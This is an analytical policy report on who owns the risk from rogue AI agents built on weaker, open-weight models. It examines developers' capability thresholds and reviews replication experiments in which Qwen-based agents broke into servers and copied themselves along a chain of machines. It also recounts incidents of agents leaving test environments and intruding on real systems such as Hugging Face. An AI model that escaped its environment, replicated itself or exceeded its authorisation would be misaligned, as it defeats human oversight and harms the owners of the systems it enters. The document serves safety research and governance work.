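# AI research automation thresholds and responsibility for rogue agents built on weaker models

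## Rogue agents, open-weight models and what it means to own a risk

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns the model's output into actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A rogue agent is one that keeps acting outside the control of any person or organisation, whether it escaped or somebody released it. Suppose a rogue agent runs on a small model that anybody can download, and starts copying itself from one badly secured machine to the next. Which people or organisations are responsible for detecting and stopping it?

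In 2026, the CleverHans research group at the University of Toronto built a program of roughly this kind and ran it inside an isolated virtual network. The program was a worm, software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and it needed only a downloadable model on a single graphics processor. It used no AI company's service, so no AI company could have refused its requests or closed its account.

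Most of the effort to manage dangerous AI goes to the most capable models and the companies that build them. Those companies' published safety policies once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but they now put most weight on whether AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research. That change may have left nobody responsible for the risk from cheap, weak agents.

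### Weights, harnesses and thresholds

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well, and the final weights are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

With a hosted model, the weights (the model's trained parameters) stay on the provider's computers. A customer sends text over the internet, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and gets text back. The provider can refuse a request, close an account or retire the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot switch it off or recall it. Developers usually build in some safeguards before they publish, for example by training the model to refuse to write malware. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026),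 a report on the governance of open-weight AI, users can get past these safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model a little further) or jailbreaking (wording a prompt to defeat them).

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A sub-frontier model is clearly weaker and usually much cheaper to run. A company can host a sub-frontier model without releasing its weights, and an open-weight model isn't necessarily weak. *Beyond the Binary* describes the gap between open and closed models as closing fast.

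A model by itself only turns text into text. An agent harness is the software that lets a model use tools, run commands and continue a task over many steps. The harness works in a loop, sending the model a goal, notes from earlier steps and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it and includes the result in its next message to the model. OpenClaw, which drew a surge of interest from late January 2026, is a much-studied example. *Agents of Chaos*, a study run that February, describes it as an open-source framework connecting a language model to persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels. An OpenClaw agent therefore has three separable parts: the model's weights, the harness, and a handful of text files that hold its instructions and memories.

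A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the weights, or a fuller argument for safety. If tests show that a new model has reached the threshold, the developer has to meet these requirements before going ahead. A research automation threshold is a capability threshold defined by how far AI can replace AI researchers or speed up AI progress. Developers may also consider marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. Each weak model may add almost no risk by this measure, even if weak models are dangerous collectively.

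### What "rogue AI" runs together

The phrase became common in the summer of 2026, after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July the company said it had reported an attacker to law enforcement for using an AI agent to get into its systems. Five days later it emerged that the agent had acted without a human attacker, according to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026). The agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and had left a test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark.

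Some experts dislike calling such an agent "rogue". Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok but had pursued its test objective much further than the researchers intended. Defining a rogue agent as one that nobody controls avoids the dispute about motive, since it then makes no difference whether the agent's goal is ordinary or hostile.

The AI safety writer Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four kinds of event that the phrase covers:

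- **Breaking in** is unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day.
- **Breaking out** means getting past the limits of the environment in which the developer meant to keep the agent.
- **Full escape** goes further. The agent keeps running on machines outside its developer's control, for instance because it has copied its weights there.
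- **Insider infiltration** happens within an organisation, when an agent turns access that it legitimately holds against the people who granted it. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, explains why ordinary security controls cope badly here: agents can work with valid credentials, and they improvise.

In October 2026 Sourbut classed breaking in and breaking out as things that had already happened, and full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical but perhaps near. The Hugging Face case involved both breaking in and breaking out, but some cases are harder to classify. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an August analysis from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, places three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. It describes models that broke through their intended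 boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. According to Anthropic's account of its own incidents, quoted by the risk-management company Interos, its model Claude never copied itself out or deliberately tried to leave the test environment. Interos blames a misconfigured test. If that is right, Claude broke in without deliberately breaking out.

The weights of an open-weight model are public, so nobody has to steal them, and a downloaded copy runs from the start on a machine that the model's developer does not control. An agent built on one therefore starts in roughly the position that a closed model would reach by fully escaping. To spread, it only needs to break into more machines or rent them.

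### Copying weights and copying instructions

Autonomous replication occurs when an agent, without human help, sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model that continues its task, on another machine. The difficulty depends on what the agent has to copy.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, is about agents that spread by copying only the files that make one agent different from another, without the model's weights. It estimates that these files come to about 50 kilobytes for an OpenClaw agent and might reach a megabyte with a long history and a to-do list, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters fill about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the megabyte would take about one second to send and the terabyte more than nine days.

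The essay gives a harmless example. A user tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, then goes to bed. The agent uses her hosting login to create the server, installs OpenClaw from its public repository, copies over its instruction files and starts the new instance. Two agents now run with the same instructions. The user asked for the second one, pays for it and can delete it. If she forgets about it, or if it runs on a network that no person administers, it has become a rogue agent or something close to one.

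This kind of copy still has no model of its own. At each step it sends a request to a hosted model, and the provider can stop answering. (RepliBench, a set of replication tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, labels this case "API only".) But the provider must first distinguish the agent from ordinary customers, and once cut off, the harness can send its requests to a different provider. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggested that only the most sophisticated models available when it was published could keep an agent going for long. If so, a few companies could together have cut off most such agents. It predicted that this would change as more models, including open ones, reached the same level.

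An agent that runs on its own copy of the model's weights does not depend on a provider. If the weights are secret, the agent has to get them past the developer's security, and some laboratories have begun to build safeguards against this. If the weights are public, the agent can download them to a new machine, but that machine must be powerful enough to run the model. In this case, a smaller, weaker model makes it easier for the agent to spread because more machines can run it.

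### Rogue agents and ordinary malware

Criminals already run software that spreads through other people's computers. A gang typically controls the infected machines through servers, so the police can look for both the servers and the gang. In 2021 agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests over the Emotet malware, though it was spreading again within a year. A rogue agent may have no operator to arrest, and once the person who started it has lost control of it, finding that person does not stop it.

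Control again separates misuse from rogue agents. A criminal who steers an agent is misusing AI as a tool, but if the criminal launches an agent and then cannot steer it, the agent is rogue and the criminal is still to blame for launching it. Older computer worms could also run without anyone directing them, but they carried fixed code, so an administrator who closed the hole that code used was safe from it. The CleverHans worm instead used a model to reason about each target's own vulnerabilities, so closing one hole does not guarantee protection.

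These cases all look alike to the victim. Hugging Face responded for five days as if to a deliberate attack, which the security company Trend Micro considers entirely reasonable because logs record behaviour, not intent. None of the more than 17,000 actions recorded over a weekend could have shown whether a person was behind the agent. A body responsible only for criminals, or only for rogue agents, therefore cannot know at the outset whether a case belongs to it.

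### The four tasks of an owner

The owner of a risk is a body with the assigned duty and the means to detect the risk, trace its source, act against it and answer for failure.

An outbreak of food poisoning shows how the tasks can fall to different people. Forty customers fall ill after eating the same brand of cooked chicken. A few of them see a doctor, and a laboratory finds salmonella in their samples and reports it to the public health agency, which detects the outbreak when it notices too many cases. The agency's staff trace the outbreak to one factory by comparing the strains and asking the patients what they ate. A food regulator then orders the product off the shelves, and the manufacturer compensates the victims. If inspectors ignored earlier complaints about the factory, their superiors must also answer for that. No single body does everything, but the arrangement works because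 each task is assigned to someone and the laboratory has a duty to pass on what it finds.

If the forty customers were spread across forty towns and nobody had a duty to report cases, each doctor would competently treat one upset stomach and nobody would detect an outbreak. If instead the chicken came from an unlicensed van whose driver had left the country, the health agency could detect the outbreak and trace it, but still find nobody who would take responsibility for it.

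In the Hugging Face case, the tasks did get done, if imperfectly. The victim detected the intrusion itself, brought in outside forensic specialists and told the police. When it went public, it did not yet know whose model was responsible. Once the intrusion was traced to OpenAI, there was a company to hold to account, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it under existing consumer-protection law, as The Week's *Are rogue AI agents the next catastrophic threat* (2026) reports. Had the agent run on a downloaded model, it might have been traceable only to a file that thousands of people have. According to the summary in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that deliberate misuse is likewise harder to prevent and trace when the model is open-weight. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling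 Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, even though laboratories moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer's incidents.

Owning a risk takes both the duty to manage it and the means to do so. A hosting company can shut down any server it runs, but it has little reason to look for rogue agents unless somebody has made it responsible for finding them. An agent that draws no attention to itself resembles any other web application that sends requests to a model. An agency could also have the duty to find rogue agents but no way to monitor the servers.

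### The argument that nobody owns this risk

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Developers' autonomy thresholds now track research automation.** The ability to survive and spread without human help has lost its place as a trigger in its own right.
2. **Weaker models can replicate well before they can automate research.** If the two abilities arrived together, a research automation threshold would catch both.
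3. **Such agents could persist and do serious harm.** If they could not, the gap might be real and still not be worth anyone's time.
4. **No developer's threshold covers them.** This has to be true of the developers that publish weights as well as of those that host their models.
5. **No other body has the duty to deal with them.** That rules out regulators, police forces and hosting companies. It must also rule out developers acting outside their threshold policies, for example by closing the account of an agent that uses a hosted model.

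Therefore the risk from rogue agents built on weaker models has no owner.

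## What developers' thresholds measure and which models they cover

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Even so, readers can check many of the argument's assumptions about thresholds against the policies' wording, which shows whether the ability to survive and spread still triggers anything and whether any trigger covers agents built on weaker models.

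### Anthropic's automated research threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains four capability thresholds, none of which concerns replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research and development.

The research threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research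 plausibly accounts for much of the change. The doubling must be relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To double the pace of progress, a company has to fit two ordinary years of progress into one, which takes more than doubling the yearly gain. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. These gains multiply, so two ordinary years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, and the company's yearly gain has to rise from 9-fold to 81-fold.

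Anthropic warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and extending its example shows why. Suppose AI lets researchers do two years' work on algorithms in one, so that algorithms improve ninefold instead of threefold, while computing power still grows threefold. The year's total gain is then 27-fold, compared with ninefold in an ordinary year. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, progress has sped up by half, which is well short of the threshold. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, as much as they ordinarily do in three.

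In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if the company estimated that progress would be dramatically slower still without AI tools. It reasoned that whatever is holding progress back might go on cancelling out AI's contribution. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which does the same in turn, and it admits that this has proved difficult to define precisely. The decision makes sense for that purpose, but a trend in overall progress is very poor evidence about whether a particular model could keep itself running on someone else's server.

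The threshold for misaligned systems comes closer to covering rogue agents. It sets a fairly low bar for ability, requiring only a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", but it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise treats catastrophic harm from misalignment as less likely in outside use than in use inside the company. The threshold does not cover a small model running on a hijacked office computer, because nobody relies on such a model.

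Anthropic reports that it is still below the research threshold. An older, lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and in February Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic no longer has an entry-level threshold in its current policy, though it allows that adding earlier thresholds might be sensible. Under the current wording, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and had not caused the acceleration that the threshold requires. In September it rated the risk from automated research as low for the stronger Claude Mythos 5.1, which it placed well below its human researchers and engineers. When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused the company of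 gaslighting its readers in the part of the assessment on automated research.

### OpenAI's self-improvement category and its five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model that reaches either one needs safeguards. OpenAI studies the Research Categories but has not yet set thresholds for them.

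OpenAI rates a model High on self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to tighten its security. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is making the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in about four weeks. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

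OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates the model below High on self-improvement. In one of the tests behind this rating, Astra worked on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It solved 78%, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

The rating is compatible with what OpenAI says about its own laboratory, though the two fit a little awkwardly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also considered that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. But an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to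 eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. A great deal of research automation can evidently happen before a model reaches even the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds.

OpenAI lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a Research Category. It means the ability to survive, copy oneself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. The only response that the framework lists is to turn it into a Tracked Category. To qualify, its risk would have to meet five criteria:

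- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

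OpenAI says it leaves replication off its tracked list because its threat models are not yet mature enough. For rogue agents on weaker models, severity looks like the hardest criterion to meet. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is a very high bar for agents running on cheap models, and whether they could reach it depends on how long they last and what they do in that time. Replication tests such as RepliBench make the ability at least partly measurable, and the harm would arguably be hard to remedy because nobody can recall published weights. "Net new" is open to dispute, since computer worms spread without an operator long before 2021, though they could not work out a fresh attack for each machine.

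The definition of replication also excludes agents that spread by hacking, because OpenAI tracks cybersecurity abilities separately. It covers only agents that spread by other means, such as paying for servers with money they have earned or stolen.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and it does include tiers for loss of control. Its top tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects. One example is the ability to acquire resources and expand despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The framework places resource acquisition at the top of a scale of general competence, but a much weaker agent might acquire resources if nobody tried to stop it.

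### How replication lost its place

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a package of stronger security and deployment safeguards. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for AI research and demoted autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", which would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation but no automatic safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen replication abilities to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3. This leaves open that a stronger ability to replicate would justify stronger safeguards, but the current policy does not name a level at which it would.

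Until April 2025, OpenAI's Model Autonomy category combined self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication. That month, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the other two to its research categories. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading key risk areas, whereas Fortune (2025) reported that several safety specialists welcomed a stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. Both views have some merit, because replication gained its own entry but no longer affects decisions about release. Google DeepMind has also dropped the autonomy level from its framework, so autonomy thresholds now measure research automation at all three companies.

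### The range between the two abilities

A research automation threshold leaves a gap whenever replication takes less ability than automating research. Suppose, for illustration, that AI models' ability is measured on a single scale, and that replication becomes possible at level 4 and research automation at level 9. A company whose only autonomy threshold is at level 9 has no autonomy safeguard to apply to models at levels 4 to 8, although all of them can replicate.

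Waiting does not close this gap. When the best models reach level 9, the company adds safeguards only to those models. By then, models at levels 4 to 8 have become cheaper and more numerous, and some have public weights. Real abilities also don't line up on one scale, and a model could be good at research but very bad at finding a server to run on. This makes a research threshold an even less reliable guide to whether a model can replicate.

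At least one model, OpenAI's Astra, acquired skills that a rogue agent could use before it came near to automating research. OpenAI rates Astra below High on self-improvement but Critical, the top level, on cybersecurity. In one experiment, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, and experts supervised but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Because Astra is a frontier model, its results are not evidence that weak models can replicate.

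The policies also differ in how they treat smaller models. Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it has publicly deployed, so the policy covers its weaker models, but they don't reach the research threshold. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, as well as agents that substantially extend what AI can do. It tests distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if they turn out unexpectedly capable. Otherwise, a distilled or compressed version of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

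That rule suits thresholds that measure peak ability, since a smaller copy will rarely do better than the original. It works less well for replication thresholds because an agent on a smaller model can spread to more machines.

### The case for putting research automation first

The companies have a serious defence of their priorities. Anthropic argues that automating AI research could by itself make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly says that automated research could amplify other risks, including loss of control. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than it can identify and deal with them through oversight. If the companies are right, a safeguard on research automation also gives some protection against rogue agents, because it applies to the process that would produce far more dangerous ones.

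Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. A company has a limited number of people who can design and run evaluations, and it would be odd for them to spend as much time on a nuisance as on a catastrophe. This is a persuasive explanation of why frontier developers might leave weak rogue agents to somebody else, but it does not identify who that would be.

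The more specific defence is that cybersecurity thresholds already cover much of what a replicating agent needs to do. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold led it to adopt what are effectively precautions against rogue agents. After the Hugging Face breach and early signs of Astra's capabilities, the company encrypted the model's saved versions, isolated it more strictly, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop its work. It has extended a version of this monitoring to customers' agents, where the system can pause or end a conversation by itself. The dangers it planned for include an attack that could spread as a worm through widely used software, and harmful cyber operations that Astra begins without any malicious user.

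Anthropic's scaling policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so it cannot support the same defence. But the company has a separate compliance framework, written for California's law on frontier AI, that describes how it assesses cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control.

The overlap is much smaller for weaker models. To reach High on cybersecurity, a model has to remove an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. An agent could spread without doing either, for example by trying default passwords on neglected machines or renting a server with a stolen card. Cybersecurity thresholds therefore address the risk of rogue agents well for strong models that a company hosts itself, but poorly for a modest model that thousands of people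 have downloaded.

### Why one company's replication test would not close the gap

Restoring Anthropic's 2023 threshold would add little to what the company already does for its most capable models. Under the original policy, a model that reached the threshold would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic already commits to maintaining at least those safeguards for models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it treats Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as such models.

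It would do nothing about an agent running on another company's model, because the policy covers only Anthropic's own models and actions. A test at one company might still serve as a warning. If Anthropic regularly published how well its models replicate, other people could estimate when open-weight models would reach the same point. But the warning would help only if somebody else acted on it, and no one can recall weights already downloaded.

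Assessing each release by its marginal risk can also understate the total danger. Suppose ten developers have each published a model good enough to run a rogue agent. Anyone who wants to launch such an agent needs only one of these models, so the danger would be almost the same if a single developer had held its model back. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its own release added almost nothing. The ten marginal risks add up to almost zero, even if the danger from all ten models together is large. The first release did make a difference, but its developer could have pointed out that a rival was a few weeks behind.

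Both companies have rules to stop this reasoning from becoming a blanket excuse. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors and report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

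OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI ever tracked replication, the last condition would be very easy to meet when the other developer had published its weights, because almost any hosted model is more protective than one whose safeguards users can remove.

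This reflects a collective action problem, in which each developer acting alone has reason not to do what would be best if all of them did it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account of the change, adds that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

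Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, again delaying if necessary. But a model counts as highly capable only once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic makes no similar promise about models that can replicate themselves but cannot automate research.

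Both companies favour some form of compulsory rules. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them. That would protect a careful company from being undercut. But if governments adopted the frameworks as they stand, replication would still trigger no safeguards, so the change would not help with weaker rogue agents. A June proposal from Anthropic (2026) has a related limit, because it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and also have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. Anthropic conceded that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

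### What open-weight developers publish

There is less evidence about the companies that release weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. The twelve included Meta and Google DeepMind but not Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, three Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models.

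A company without a published policy may still test its models for replication, and it may report the results when it releases a model or keep them to itself. Any of the three could also have adopted a policy since the survey. But without a published policy, the company has not told outsiders in advance which test result would stop a release, so it has not committed to act on what the test finds.

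A published policy may also lack a replication threshold. METR's first survey, in August 2024, listed autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples of abilities for which companies set thresholds. Google DeepMind later removed its autonomy level, so its framework no longer provides one for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The evidence about Meta is indirect. OpenAI leaves replication off its tracked list because of five criteria, which it says Meta's framework helped to shape. Replication might well fail a similar test at Meta, but this does not show that Meta has no replication threshold.

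So the claim that no developer's threshold covers weaker rogue agents is well supported for Anthropic's scaling policy. For OpenAI, it needs an exception for agents good enough at hacking to reach the cybersecurity thresholds. For the companies that release weights, whose thresholds would matter most, the claim is plausible but not established.

### A threshold at the moment of release

One reply is that the release decision is the natural place for a threshold, because just before release is the last time a bad result on a replication test could still change what happens.

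OpenAI already treats the release of weights as a change that can trigger new testing, even for an existing model. It also says its testers should have the same access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if the weights will be public. These tests currently cover biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A developer could add a replication test by giving the fine-tuned model a good agent harness and a fixed number of attempts to set up a working copy of itself on a second machine. If the model succeeded more often than some agreed rate, the developer would keep the weights private.

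That rate is hard to choose. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better harnesses and better ways to draw those abilities out. A model that fails the test in January might pass it in December, when its weights are already on thousands of computers. A cautious developer would therefore hold back models that come anywhere near passing. But if quite weak models can replicate under easy conditions, this rule would block a large share of useful open-weight releases, most of which would never have harmed anyone.

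This gives some support to Anthropic's decision in 2024. Making one copy on an undefended machine may be too low a bar for requiring strong safeguards. A better threshold might be whether an agent can keep itself running for weeks while people try to remove it. That is closer to what makes a rogue agent dangerous, though it is much harder to test. Competition would make any version of the rule harder to maintain. Once one developer had released a model above the threshold, the others could argue that holding back a similar model would achieve nothing, and they would be nearly right if each release were judged only by the risk it added. A release threshold would do the most good if the leading open-weight developers adopted it together, before any of them had crossed it.

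A threshold adopted now would also apply only to future models. If the open-weight models people already have can replicate, the threshold could limit how capable later rogue agents become, but it could not prevent anyone from building one today.

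## What weaker models have done in replication tests

The second premise of the argument is that weaker models can replicate well before they can automate research. Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1 below its research automation threshold, and OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra below its own. Both are much stronger than the open-weight models that researchers have tested for replication, so if those models can replicate, they can do it while still far from automating research. Several experiments have tested whether they can replicate, but the experiments gave the agent very different amounts of help.

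### The tests of 2025

RepliBench, the British set of replication tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, separately tests four skills involved in replication: obtaining resources, copying model weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The frontier models of the time succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly, but Black and colleagues concluded that none of them yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

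The models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by working through a cloud provider's web pages. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), they struggled to set up copies of themselves on new machines and keep access to those machines. One of the harder tasks tested whether an agent could place copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy could then do the same.

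High scores on the component tasks are weaker evidence that a model can replicate than they look. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet that standard. An agent also has to complete all the steps in a row. If it completes each of four steps 80% of the time, it completes all four only 41% of the time. AISI therefore did not claim that a model which passed every component could replicate from start to finish.

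Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process in the same year. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Air and colleagues give its success rate as 70%. The team defined success strictly, requiring the copy to be separate from the original, work in the same way and stay running. But they gave the agent direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in or pay for anything. The remaining work was mostly routine computer administration, such as copying files, starting programs, writing short scripts and checking for errors. The result is good evidence that a mid-sized open model could install a copy of itself in 2025, but the team did not test whether it could get hold of a machine to install it on.

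### Qwen models that broke in and copied themselves

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the missing step in May 2026. Their agent had to break into a server and then transfer everything a working copy needs: the model's weights, the software that runs them and the agent harness. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and make the copy. With the open-weight models, one agent broke in and then launched a helper agent to do the copying. No person stepped in during a run, and a run succeeded if the model on the new machine answered requests.

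The researchers tested four Qwen models and several generations of Claude and GPT. In the Qwen names below, the first number before a "B" is the parameter count in billions. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts for their models.

| Model | Runs it did not refuse | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
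| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The smallest Qwen model did best, but it was also newer than the 122-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time. The two also ran in different harnesses, and with fewer than 50 usable runs each, chance could explain part of the gap. The two 35-billion-parameter models, which ran on the same hardware, offer a cleaner comparison. The older one never produced a working copy, while its successor did so in 13% of runs.

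About as many runs failed during copying as during the break-in. In its 47 runs, the 122-billion-parameter model gained full control of the target 30 times. It launched the helper in 15 of those runs, the helper found the model files in 12, and 9 runs ended with a working copy. The 27-billion-parameter model gained control in 28 of its 48 runs and transferred the weights in 27, but only 16 of the copies answered a request. Air and colleagues attribute most of these later failures to transfers that timed out and to agents that ran out of room in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A better harness could probably prevent some of them, since the researchers used general-purpose harnesses and did not tune them, or the models, for the task.

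Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the highest success rate, but it did not copy itself. The agent could not access its own weights, so the researchers had it install the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. GPT-5.4 did the same. Installing another model amounts to autonomous replication only if that model then carries on the task, and the researchers checked only that it answered requests. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open ones might manage as they catch up. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. One outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers this improvement the new part of the study.

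The Qwen copies could make further copies. After a successful run, the researchers saved the state of the new machine and used it to start an attack on another target with a different weakness. Again excluding refusals, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of these second rounds and 6% of third rounds. In a stricter version, the helper also had to launch the next agent itself, and 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy.

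The longest unassisted chain used Qwen3.6-27B and four virtual machines (simulated computers that a provider rents out) in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to an agent on the Canadian machine. It copied itself to the American machine and started the copy, which did the same on the next machine, and so on until the chain reached India after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it. One run can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a model of this size can pass a task from machine to machine without help.

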